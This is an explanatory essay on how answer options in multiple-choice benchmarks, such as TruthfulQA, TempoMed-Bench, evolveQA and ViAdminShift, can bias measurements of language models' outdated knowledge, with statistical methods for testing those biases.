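TruthfulQA, a 2021 benchmark, tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. It was designed for free-form answers, so it includes several versions of each right and wrong answer for comparison with a model's answer. A multiple-choice version, drawn from the same material, gives one correct answer and four or five wrong ones per question. Some of the wrong ones are paraphrases of each other.

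If several options name the same person and only one option can be correct, a test-taker can easily rule those options out. Given "Keir Starmer", "Sir Keir Starmer", "Starmer, the former prosecutor" and "Andy Burnham", anyone could pick Burnham without having heard of him. The researchers originally computed the probability of each answer separately, so the model never saw the options side by side. Later users showed the model all the options at once, which made the trick possible. Alex Turner drew attention to the problem in a blog post.

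Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) replied with a new version of their benchmark in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*. Each question has just two options, the correct answer and the misconception that the question is about. They chose the wrong answers by hand and matched them to the correct ones in format and length where they could. Current models' scores on the two versions were very highly correlated. Most models scored higher on the new version and none did much worse. Evans and colleagues conclude that models had made little use of the trick and that past results are probably valid, but they advise switching to the new version in case future models exploit it.

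The correlation is reassuring about rankings, but the higher scores are weaker evidence than they look, because it is easier to guess between two options than among five. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest would score 68% on the old version, with five options, and 80% on the new one, with two. If paraphrases let it rule out three of the four wrong answers on each old-version question it doesn't know, it would score 80% there too. So a model could use paraphrases this way on every question it didn't know and still score no higher on the old version than on the new one.

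In a test of outdated knowledge, the repair would leave only the current and the outdated answer as options, so there would be no distractors that were never correct from which to estimate guessing.

### The current answer is option A

Guan's team told the model that wrote TempoMed-Bench to make the current answer option A and the outdated answer option B. This makes checking easy, but a tested model that favored the letter A or the first option would seem to have medical knowledge. To reduce that risk, the team tested each question in its original form and in two altered forms. Their paper describes three ways of altering a question, which differ in what they can correct, but doesn't say which two the team used.

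| Version of the question | Letter of the current answer | Place of the current answer | Preference that still helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A | First | For A, or for first place |
| Lines reordered, each option keeping its letter | A | Varies | For A |
| Contents moved to other letters | Varies | Varies | None on average |
| Letters replaced, for example by X, Y, Z and W | X | First | For first place |

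Only moving the answers to different letters controls for both a preference for the letter A and a preference for the first position. Reordering the lines can't reveal a preference for A, because the current answer keeps its label. Replacing the letters leaves the current answer in the same place, so it can't reveal a preference for the first position.

The published results seem to pool all three versions, which dilutes a preference for the first option but doesn't remove it. Suppose a model doesn't know the answer to 28% of the questions, the share estimated earlier for Llama-3.1-8B, and always picks the first option on those. Suppose also that the three versions are the original, one with new letters and one with moved contents. In the first two, the current answer comes first, so correct guesses add 28 percentage points to the model's score. In the third, they add 7. The average is 21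 points, whereas evenly spread guesses would add 7.

The same habit would also make guessing look rarer than it is. This model would choose a never-correct distractor only in the version with moved contents, so its never-correct rate would be 4.7% instead of 14%. Anyone who estimated guessing from that rate would conclude that the model guessed on about 9% of the questions.

The year swap reverses the effect, because the correct answer in the original order becomes B. A bias towards A therefore raises a model's score on the newer guideline and lowers it on the older one.

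We don't know whether the tested models prefer option A, although Fei and colleagues had to allow for such preferences in their own analysis. The shuffling experiment by Cao's team doesn't settle this, because ordinary benchmarks spread the correct answers over all the letters, so a preference for A helps on some questions and hurts on others. In TempoMed-Bench's original order, that preference always helps. Separate scores for the three versions would show whether the models have it, and Guan and colleagues must already have the data.

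### The current answer is the longest

The options in the TempoMed-Bench question about radiotherapy checklists differ in length, although the benchmark's prompt specified similar lengths. The current answer is 41 words long, the outdated one 34, and the two never-correct distractors 23 and 28. The current answer is also the most cautious of the four, since it limits automation to selected items and provides for regular updates.

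It also repeats the phrase "out-of-tolerance alerts" from the stem, which no other option does. The prompt included a warning against repeating a distinctive phrase from the stem in only one option.

The obesity question has the same pattern, but weaker. Its current answer has 23 words, and the others have 17, 11 and 19. The shortest is a distractor that was never correct, and it bases the diagnosis "solely" on the waist while "disregarding" everything else. Such sweeping wording is a familiar sign of a wrong answer in exams.

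Two questions out of 721 are too few to show that the current answer is usually the longest. If length were random, it would be the longest in both one time in 16. Still, there is reason to expect the pattern to be common, because revised guidelines often keep the old criterion and add a condition, which makes an accurate summary of the new advice longer. The Korean society, for example, added a measure of body fat to BMI. The questions are public, so anyone could check this by counting the words in each option.

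If the pattern did hold, it would raise scores on the newer guidelines and lower them on the older ones. A model that knows what both guidelines say for 40% of the questions, and guesses blindly on the rest, would score 55% for either year. Suppose instead that it picks the longest option whenever it doesn't know, and that the current answer is the longest in 70% of questions and the outdated answer in 10%. It would then score 40 + 42 = 82% for the newer year and 40 + 6 = 46% for the older one. Its accuracy on the older guidelines would be only 56% of its accuracy on the newer ones, even though it knows both equally well. For the real models, this ratio was 25% to 54%.

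Nobody has shown that length accounts for any of that gap. Models don't always use an available cue. Li and Goyal's untrained models, for example, didn't pick out the correct answers by their shortness, though there was little reason to expect them to prefer short answers. A preference for long, careful answers seems more likely, because people tend to reward them when rating a chatbot's replies during training.

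### Options written by a language model

A language model wrote all the options in TempoMed-Bench, but Guan and colleagues don't say which one. If it was an OpenAI model, the phrasing of the correct answers might resemble GPT-5's own output more than Llama's, which could help GPT-5 pick them. There is little direct evidence on whether models do better on questions written by a model from their own family.

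*When Facts Change* (Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues, 2025) allows a rough check of whether a model has an advantage on multiple-choice questions it helped build. The study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to build the questions, then tested 12 models, including two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the same facts with and without options. On facts that had not changed, the older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest multiple-choice score in all three subject areas. When the models answered freely, GPT-5-mini came first in two areas and tied for first in the third. These results are consistent with a small advantage for the model that built the questions. But Claude's leads over GPT-5-mini were only 1.4 to 4.4 points, which could easily be chance, and on facts that had changed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't come first in any area.

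Who writes the distractors can matter even without favouritism, as it did for the two model-written sets that Zotos and colleagues compared. But model-written distractors don't necessarily give the answer away. In *SciCustom*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026) turn existing scientific questions and answers into multiple-choice tests by having a language model add the wrong options. They tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 500 of these items, showing it the options and a simplified question but not the scientific context needed to answer it. It was right 22% of the time, which they describe as close to random guessing.

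This is a good result, but the test wasn't purely choices-only, since the model still saw a simplified question. The result is also weak evidence about TempoMed-Bench. In SciCustom, the correct answers come from existing data and only the distractors are new, whereas a model wrote all four options in TempoMed-Bench, basing two on real guidelines and inventing the other two. A test-taker who could tell real medical advice from invented advice could rule out the two invented options and would only have to guess between the old and new recommendations.

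### Recognising an answer and recalling it

Even without any of these cues, a multiple-choice question could overstate how often a model will give the current answer in conversation, because the question lists that answer among its options. Nakshatri and colleagues' evolveQA benchmark measures the size of this effect.

The questions draw on three dated public records: Amazon's announcements about its cloud services (AWS), Microsoft's updates about its own (Azure), and the World Health Organization's reports on disease outbreaks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found details that had changed over time and wrote questions about them. One asks how many AWS regions support Kendra, a search service. The answer changed from 4 to 5 and later to 7. The correct answer depends on the model's knowledge cutoff, so a model isn't marked wrong for missing a later change. There are 717 to 922 questions, depending on the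 cutoff. About 1,200 questions on unchanged facts from the same records provide a baseline.

Claude Sonnet 4 judged the free-form answers. It was given each reply along with the current answer and the earlier ones, and classed the reply as current, outdated or otherwise wrong. The table gives the average accuracy of the 12 models, calculated from their published scores.

| Source of the facts | Changed facts, free answer | Changed facts, with options | Unchanged facts, free answer | Unchanged facts, with options |
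|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 20.6% | 63.2% | 36.6% | 74.5% |
| Azure | 21.9% | 68.9% | 35.1% | 69.7% |
| WHO | 34.9% | 70.3% | 58.8% | 81.2% |

Adding answer options greatly raised scores for both changed and unchanged facts. On AWS, the gain was 43 points for changed facts and 38 for unchanged ones, so most of it has nothing to do with outdated knowledge. On Azure and WHO, the gain was 12 to 13 points larger for changed facts than for unchanged ones.

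In the Azure results, the models did about as well on changed facts as on unchanged ones with options, but their free answers showed a gap of 13 points. A researcher who used only the multiple-choice format would find almost no problem with outdated knowledge.

When models answered freely, 23% to 55% of their answers were outdated, depending on the model and the subject. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, gave the current answer to 23% of the AWS questions and an outdated one to 55%. When it could choose from a list, it picked the current answer 63% of the time.

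Nakshatri and colleagues then checked which option a model chose from the list when its free answer had been outdated. On average, a model picked the current option for 32% of these questions on WHO, 41% on Azure and 45% on AWS. They conclude that models often know the current answer but fail to recall it. Two later papers, *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) and *ViAdminShift* (2026), summarize evolveQA similarly.

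Yet in all three areas, the models picked the current option less than half the time. Some of those picks will also have been lucky guesses. If there were four options and the models guessed at random whenever they didn't know, they would have recognised only 10% of the current answers on WHO, 22% on Azure and 27% on AWS. This correction may be too large, because a model that firmly believes an outdated answer will choose it if it's listed, and so never pick the current one by luck. The uncorrected figures would then be closer to the truth. So the models probably recognised between a tenth and a little under half of the current answers they had failed to give.

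Nakshatri and colleagues included the outdated answer as a distractor in only some questions, which they analyzed separately. In every subject area, all 12 models scored 2 to 15 points lower on these questions than on the full set. This agrees with Li and Goyal's finding that an outdated answer lowers scores, but the evidence is less clean because it compares different questions instead of exchanging a distractor in the same ones. These questions were also somewhat harder for many models in free form.

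Options can help a model recall an answer, but they can also clarify what the question is asking for. When Nakshatri and colleagues specified the exact product or disease, topic and detail that each free-response question was about, the models' accuracy rose by up to 11 points. Stating the date generally didn't help. Some of the models' difficulty with free responses therefore came from ambiguity in the questions, which a list of options would have cleared up.

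A model can choose the correct option without being able to recall the answer, but the list can also mislead a model that answered correctly without it. On the Azure questions about unchanged facts, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave 17 correct free answers but then chose a wrong option for the same fact.

### The case for free answers

When a person asks a chatbot about a changed rule, the chatbot has no list of answers to choose from. A test with free answers is closer to that situation, and it removes every cue discussed so far that depends on the options. It can also still detect outdated answers, as EvoWiki's open questions showed. Li and Goyal's results on sixty indirect questions suggest that even this kind of test may overestimate the models, since they often failed to use a new fact when the question didn't ask about it directly.

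Free answers have to be graded, though, and grading introduces errors. When people checked a sample of 100 replies, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 had graded about 96% of them correctly. Most of its mistakes were confusions between outdated and otherwise wrong answers, the distinction that matters most here. People also judged only about 92% of the reference answers correct.

Because Claude Sonnet 4 was marking other Claude models, Nakshatri and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini mark the Claude replies, to check whether the first judge favoured its own family. They report the same general pattern with both judges. Judging from the percentages, GPT-4.1-mini seems to have marked only the questions whose old answer had become false. On those, it accepted more of the Claude models' answers as current than Claude Sonnet 4 did in all 12 comparisons, by 1 to 16 points. This shows no sign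 of favouritism towards Claude, although a full check would also need both judges to mark OpenAI's models. The size of the differences is a more serious problem, because a judge that is 96% accurate should rarely differ from another good judge by 16 points. At least one of them was therefore unreliable on some of these questions.

Free answers still require a careful definition of "outdated". Amazon has added several ways for Kendra to identify who is searching, and all of them still work. A model that names the oldest one is correct, but a judge comparing its answer with a list ordered by date may call it outdated. The writer of a multiple-choice question can prevent this by leaving such facts out or checking each distractor. Free answers can't be checked beforehand because nobody knows what the model will say.

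In a format between these two, the model judges whether a single statement is true. Nakshatri and colleagues paired each true statement with a false one and gave credit only when a model judged both correctly. The pairing was necessary because, on unchanged facts, Gemma 3 4B said yes to about 81% of the true statements but also to 63% of the false ones.

TempoMed-Bench could support free-text answers, because it stores the original passage from each guideline. The stem would stay the same, including the year, and a judge would compare the reply with both passages. Advice about a patient is much harder to mark than a short fact like the number of regions, because it may agree with the new guideline on one point and the old one on another. Doctors would have to decide in advance which point determines whether a reply counts as current. For the Korean woman with a BMI of 24.2, that could be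 whether the reply diagnoses obesity.

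## How can one test whether a choice of options biases the results?

The most direct test is to change one option and ask the same question again. Li and Goyal replaced a distractor that was never correct with the old fact, and Ling and colleagues added "Unknown". A benchmark builder can run both comparisons, and a few more, on a single set of questions.

### Changing one option at a time

Suppose each question has five options, as in TempoMed-Bench. The benchmark's builder first runs this original version, then runs other versions, each with one change to the options. The stem, the instructions and the order of the options stay the same.

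| Change to the original | Possible result | Explanation this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| None (run it again) | Few answers change | Differences between versions are mostly random variation |
| Remove "I do not know" | Accuracy is about 25% on the questions the model had declined | The option hid knowledge that the model had |
| Replace "I do not know" with a city name | Models almost never pick the city | Any fifth option would have attracted those answers |
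| Replace the outdated answer with another never-correct distractor | The new distractor gets far fewer choices than the outdated answer did | Any plausible wrong answer would have been as attractive |

If the models instead choose the new distractor as often as they chose the outdated answer, the builder has no evidence that they were recalling old advice.

The city name is meant as a neutral extra option. The random words in Ling's experiment weren't neutral, because the instructions implied a meaning for them. A cleaner test would not mention the fifth option in the instructions for either version.

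The replacement for the outdated answer should match the original in length and detail. A single replacement may be unusually weak or tempting, so it is safer to write two or three for each question and average the results. The builder should also record which options the model picks once the outdated answer is replaced, because a shift to the current answer suggests that the model knew the new advice, while an even spread across the options suggests that it didn't.

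The effect of replacing the outdated answer may also depend on whether "I do not know" is on the list, because a model that would otherwise choose the outdated answer may abstain instead of choosing another. Running the replacement both with and without that option would show whether it does. Position preferences and giveaways in the wording need separate tests, such as shuffling the options or hiding the stem.

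### Questions whose answer has not changed

A change that makes models pick the current answer more often isn't always an improvement. A prompt that hints at a recent revision may simply push a model away from whatever it learned first. Control questions can reveal this because their answers haven't changed, so a model that moves away from what it learned first will get them wrong.

*ViAdminShift* (November 2026) takes its control questions from the same event as its other questions. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam cut its provinces from 63 to 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 wards, the lowest level of local government, with 3,321. Official tables list which old wards went into each new one, so a program could fill in the 7,995 questions and answers from templates. Two-thirds of the questions are multiple choice. When the reform changed the answer, the options include the old answer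 and nearby new provinces or wards.

For example, one question asks which province the commune of Hòa Hiệp is in and gives its old district and province. The current answer is Ho Chi Minh City, and the outdated one is Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu, a province that the reform merged into Ho Chi Minh City. The reform did not affect the commune of Mù Cả in Lai Châu province, so that commune can serve as a control.

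Most questions about wards fall into four groups, depending on whether the province merged and whether the ward changed. Seven small models that didn't know about the reform got 73% to 91% right on the controls, where neither had changed, and 0% to 1% where both had. When both had changed, 88% to 95% of their answers matched the map before the reform. The control results rule out an inability to handle the questions as the reason these models failed.

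Correct answers to the control questions don't show that the models know Vietnamese geography, because each question names the place it asks about and a model can simply repeat the name. The researchers warn about this, and they also left 779 questions out of the comparison because the new answer could be copied from the question. The two mixed groups are hard to interpret because 54% and 76% of their questions ask for a name that didn't change.

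In a separate test, models answered short questions in their own words. At least 20 of 67 models knew about the reform, meaning that they named the new province for at least half of the test wards when the question mentioned the reorganisation. But when the question had no date, 14 of those 20 named the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers. Starting the question with "as of" and a recent month raised this figure to as much as 100%.

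A neutral control, here a phrase without content, can show whether part of the date's effect comes from adding any extra phrase. Such a phrase added at most 5 points when the question didn't name the old province. But when the question did name it, the phrase raised the share of answers in which Claude Opus 5.5 put the new province first from 65% to 92%. Part of the date's effect on that model was therefore unrelated to time.

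When the question included a date, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 started assigning wards to neighbouring provinces that the reform had not put them in, and their accuracy on unchanged wards fell by about 20 points. A test with only changed wards would have shown only the improvement from adding the date.

TempoMed-Bench could include questions about recommendations that have not changed, with one of the three distractors that were never correct written to resemble older advice. If models chose these imitations as often as they choose real outdated answers, the style of the outdated answers would explain those choices better than the models' memory of old advice.

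### How large does a difference have to be?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. For 721 questions and 70% accuracy, the margin is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/721) = 0.033, or 3.3 percentage points

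On TempoMed-Bench, Guan and colleagues report scores of 71.11% for GPT-4.1 and 70.69% for GPT-5. This 0.4-point gap means little, and GPT-5 is more accurate on the questions each model attempted. If the two models' results had a correlation of 0.5 across questions, the benchmark would need about 46,000 questions for the gap to exceed its margin of error.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent. On DROP, a benchmark with many questions about each text passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one. TempoMed-Bench may have a milder form of this problem, because several questions can come from one revised guideline.

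*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that the usual margins of error are too narrow for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. If a model gets 0 of 80 questions right, the usual formula gives a margin of zero, although the true rate could be as high as 4.5% for independent questions. *ViAdminShift* reports this result for a control set of 80 wards, but the wards came from only 24 old provinces, so the paper puts the upper limit at 14.2%.

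Versions of a benchmark that share their stems allow a more sensitive comparison, question by question. Suppose a model answers 721 questions without an "unknown" option and then again with one:

| | Correct with "unknown" | Not correct with "unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without "unknown" | 445 | 60 |
| Not correct without "unknown" | 35 | 181 |

The model lost 60 correct answers and gained 35, so its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 66.6%. McNemar's test looks only at these 95 changed questions. If the option had no effect on accuracy, each would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a coin. In the form given by *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), the test statistic is

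(|60 − 35| − 1)²/(60 + 35) = 576/95 = 6.06

Chance alone gives a value above 3.84 5% of the time, and a value of 6.06 or more about 1.4% of the time. When few answers change, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly, as *MameLoshnLM* (2026) does. If the builder had treated the two runs as tests on different questions, the same fall of 3.5 points would have been 1.4 standard errors, too small to count as evidence.

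Being allowed to abstain is no obvious reason for a wrong answer to become right, so the 35 gains are probably random variation. Such variation can be large. In three runs of the same 80 *ViAdminShift* questions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the same kind of answer every time on only 56% of them. Running the original version twice would show how many gains and losses to expect when nothing has changed.

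McNemar's test also doesn't show whether the lost answers reflected knowledge. If a model chose the new option on 100 questions where it had been guessing blindly among four answers, it would lose 25 correct answers on average, which equals the net loss in the example.

Shuffled copies of a question don't count as new questions. Treating the three versions of each TempoMed-Bench question as independent would shrink the margin of error from 3.3 points to 1.9, but if a model always gives the same answer whatever the order, the extra copies add no information. Counting every question in the McNemar example three times would turn 60 and 35 into 180 and 105, and the probability of such a result by chance would seem to fall from 1.4% to about 0.001%.

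The remedy is to average the three answers to each question and calculate the standard error from the 721 averages. Shuffling still helps because it evens out the effects of order, but it can't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having chosen these 721 questions and not others.

Testing many models or versions creates false alarms. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and compared all six pairs. At the usual 5% significance level, at least one pair appeared to differ in 19% of the simulations. With six real models and 1,497 questions, 5 of the 15 pairs seemed to differ, but only 3 still did after correcting for the number of tests.

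The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The result of 1.4% passes with three comparisons on one model, where the threshold is 1.7%, but fails with the same three comparisons on 14 models, where the threshold is 0.12%. A builder should therefore decide in advance which comparisons matter.

### Options that work differently for different models

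An option may favour some models over others even if it barely changes the average score. To find such options, the builder can group the models, for example by developer or by early and late cutoff, and calculate the share of each group that chooses each option on every question. If models from one developer keep choosing a distractor that few other models choose, someone should check whether it is correct under a different guideline.

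Testing researchers check for bias by looking for differential item functioning. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) defines this as test-takers of equal ability from different groups having systematically different chances of answering a question correctly. The comparison has to account for ability because groups may choose differently when one knows more than the other. A common method is to predict each answer from the test-taker's ability and group, and flag the question if group still helps predict the answer once ability is known.

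"Equal ability" is hard to establish for language models. Matching models by their total score is circular, because the total includes the suspect questions. The total also depends on how the test's builder treats abstentions. On TempoMed-Bench, for example, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-14B have almost the same plain accuracy but very different accuracy on the questions they attempt. Statistics from human exams can't solve this problem either. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that a question's measured properties may not carry over from people to language models.

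Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, faced a similar problem when they gave about 100 models the same questions in several languages. A translation can make the whole test harder, so equal scores in two languages don't mean equal ability. To put the English version and each translation on the same scale, they used as anchors the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking was most stable across languages. Then they checked whether each remaining question had become harder or easier than expected from the anchors.

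On average, 48.3% of the mathematics questions and 31.8% of the general exam questions had shifted significantly compared with English. The average shift for the exam questions was 1.5 on the log-odds scale, enough to lower a 50% chance of a correct answer to 18%.

The same approach could compare two sets of options. The same models would answer both versions, so each model would be its own match, and control questions with identical options in both versions could be the anchors. The analysis would then show which questions became harder by more than the general effect of the change.

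Comparing groups of different models is much less reliable. Suppose two groups of 12 models do equally well on the control questions, but on another question, 9 models in one group and 4 in the other pick the current answer. A gap this large, 75% against 33%, would arise by chance about one time in ten, so dozens of 721 questions could show one even if the groups did not really differ.

Small groups can also produce absurd estimates. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* reports a shift of 76.61 on the log-odds scale for one exam question, which would multiply the odds of a correct answer by more than 10²⁷. Such estimates typically arise when ability and group together predict every answer perfectly, which happens easily with few test-takers.

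Results from different models are also not independent, because a tendency shared by one family of models can look like a general pattern. The 14 models in TempoMed-Bench come from five developers. Stanford AIMS Lab's *LLM-Uncertainty-Bench* provides scores for every option from 25 models on 49,931 questions, each with six options that include "I don't know" and "None of the above". These scores are useful for studying how often models choose each option, but 22 of the 25 models belong to five families.

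A difference between groups of models may reflect what they know rather than a biased option. For example, two models can do equally well overall while only the one with the later training cutoff knows a 2025 guideline. Before attributing such a difference to an option, the test's builder should replace that option and see whether the difference disappears.

### Auditing questions by the probabilities of their options

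Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, look at the probability that a model gives each option, including those it doesn't choose. They record two numbers for each question. One is the probability of the model's favourite option. The other, called normalised residual entropy, measures how evenly the remaining probability is spread. If *q*ᵢ is option *i*'s share of that remainder and there are *m* options in all, it is

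*H* = −Σ *q*ᵢ log₂ *q*ᵢ / log₂(*m* − 1)

Suppose a model gives Burnham 70%, Starmer 24%, and Streeting and Miliband 3% each. The last three split the remaining 30% in shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so *H* is 0.58. *H* would be 1 if each of the three had 10%, and 0 if Starmer had the full 30%.

A low value may mean that most of the distractors in an ordinary question are weak, but in a question with an outdated answer it may only mean that the old fact is the model's second choice, as the writer intended. Song and Park also found that the values for individual questions had almost no correlation between models, so they use this measure only to describe whole benchmarks.

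To find faulty questions, researchers replaced all the distractors with city names. The correct answer should then be obvious, and the average accuracy of three small open models on a sample of 1,000 MMLU questions rose from 60.2% to 98.6%. Across 4,000 questions from four benchmarks, 30 failures remained for people to inspect. The replacement had caused 21 of them. For instance, a city name is also correct when a question asks which option is *not* an example of something. The other nine pointed to possible faults, including three wrong answer keys and three ambiguous questions.

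However, the method misses many flawed questions. Experts had already checked 373 of the MMLU questions for MMLU-Redux and found nine flawed. The city-name test flagged only two questions, both among the nine. When Song and Park also had GPT-4o-mini look for unclear wording, the combined methods flagged 11 questions and caught four of the nine. With only nine known flawed questions, these detection rates are very uncertain.

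For a benchmark like TempoMed-Bench, the city-name test removes the outdated answer, so it can't reveal when that answer is still medically acceptable, as surgery is in the rectal cancer example. Replacing only the two never-correct distractors would test the old recommendation directly against the new one. Doctors could then review the questions on which several strong models clearly prefer the old one.

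Comparing option sets by the model's probabilities can also be more sensitive than comparing them by accuracy. Suppose the model assigns 60% to the current answer and 20% to the outdated one before the builder adds "I do not know". A fall to 45% and 15% would mean the new option took the same proportion from each, whereas a fall to 58% and 5% would mean it mainly replaced the outdated answer. Accuracy would not change in either case, because the current answer would still be the model's top choice. This method only works for models whose probabilities are available and that answer without reasoning first, which excludes many of the strongest ones.
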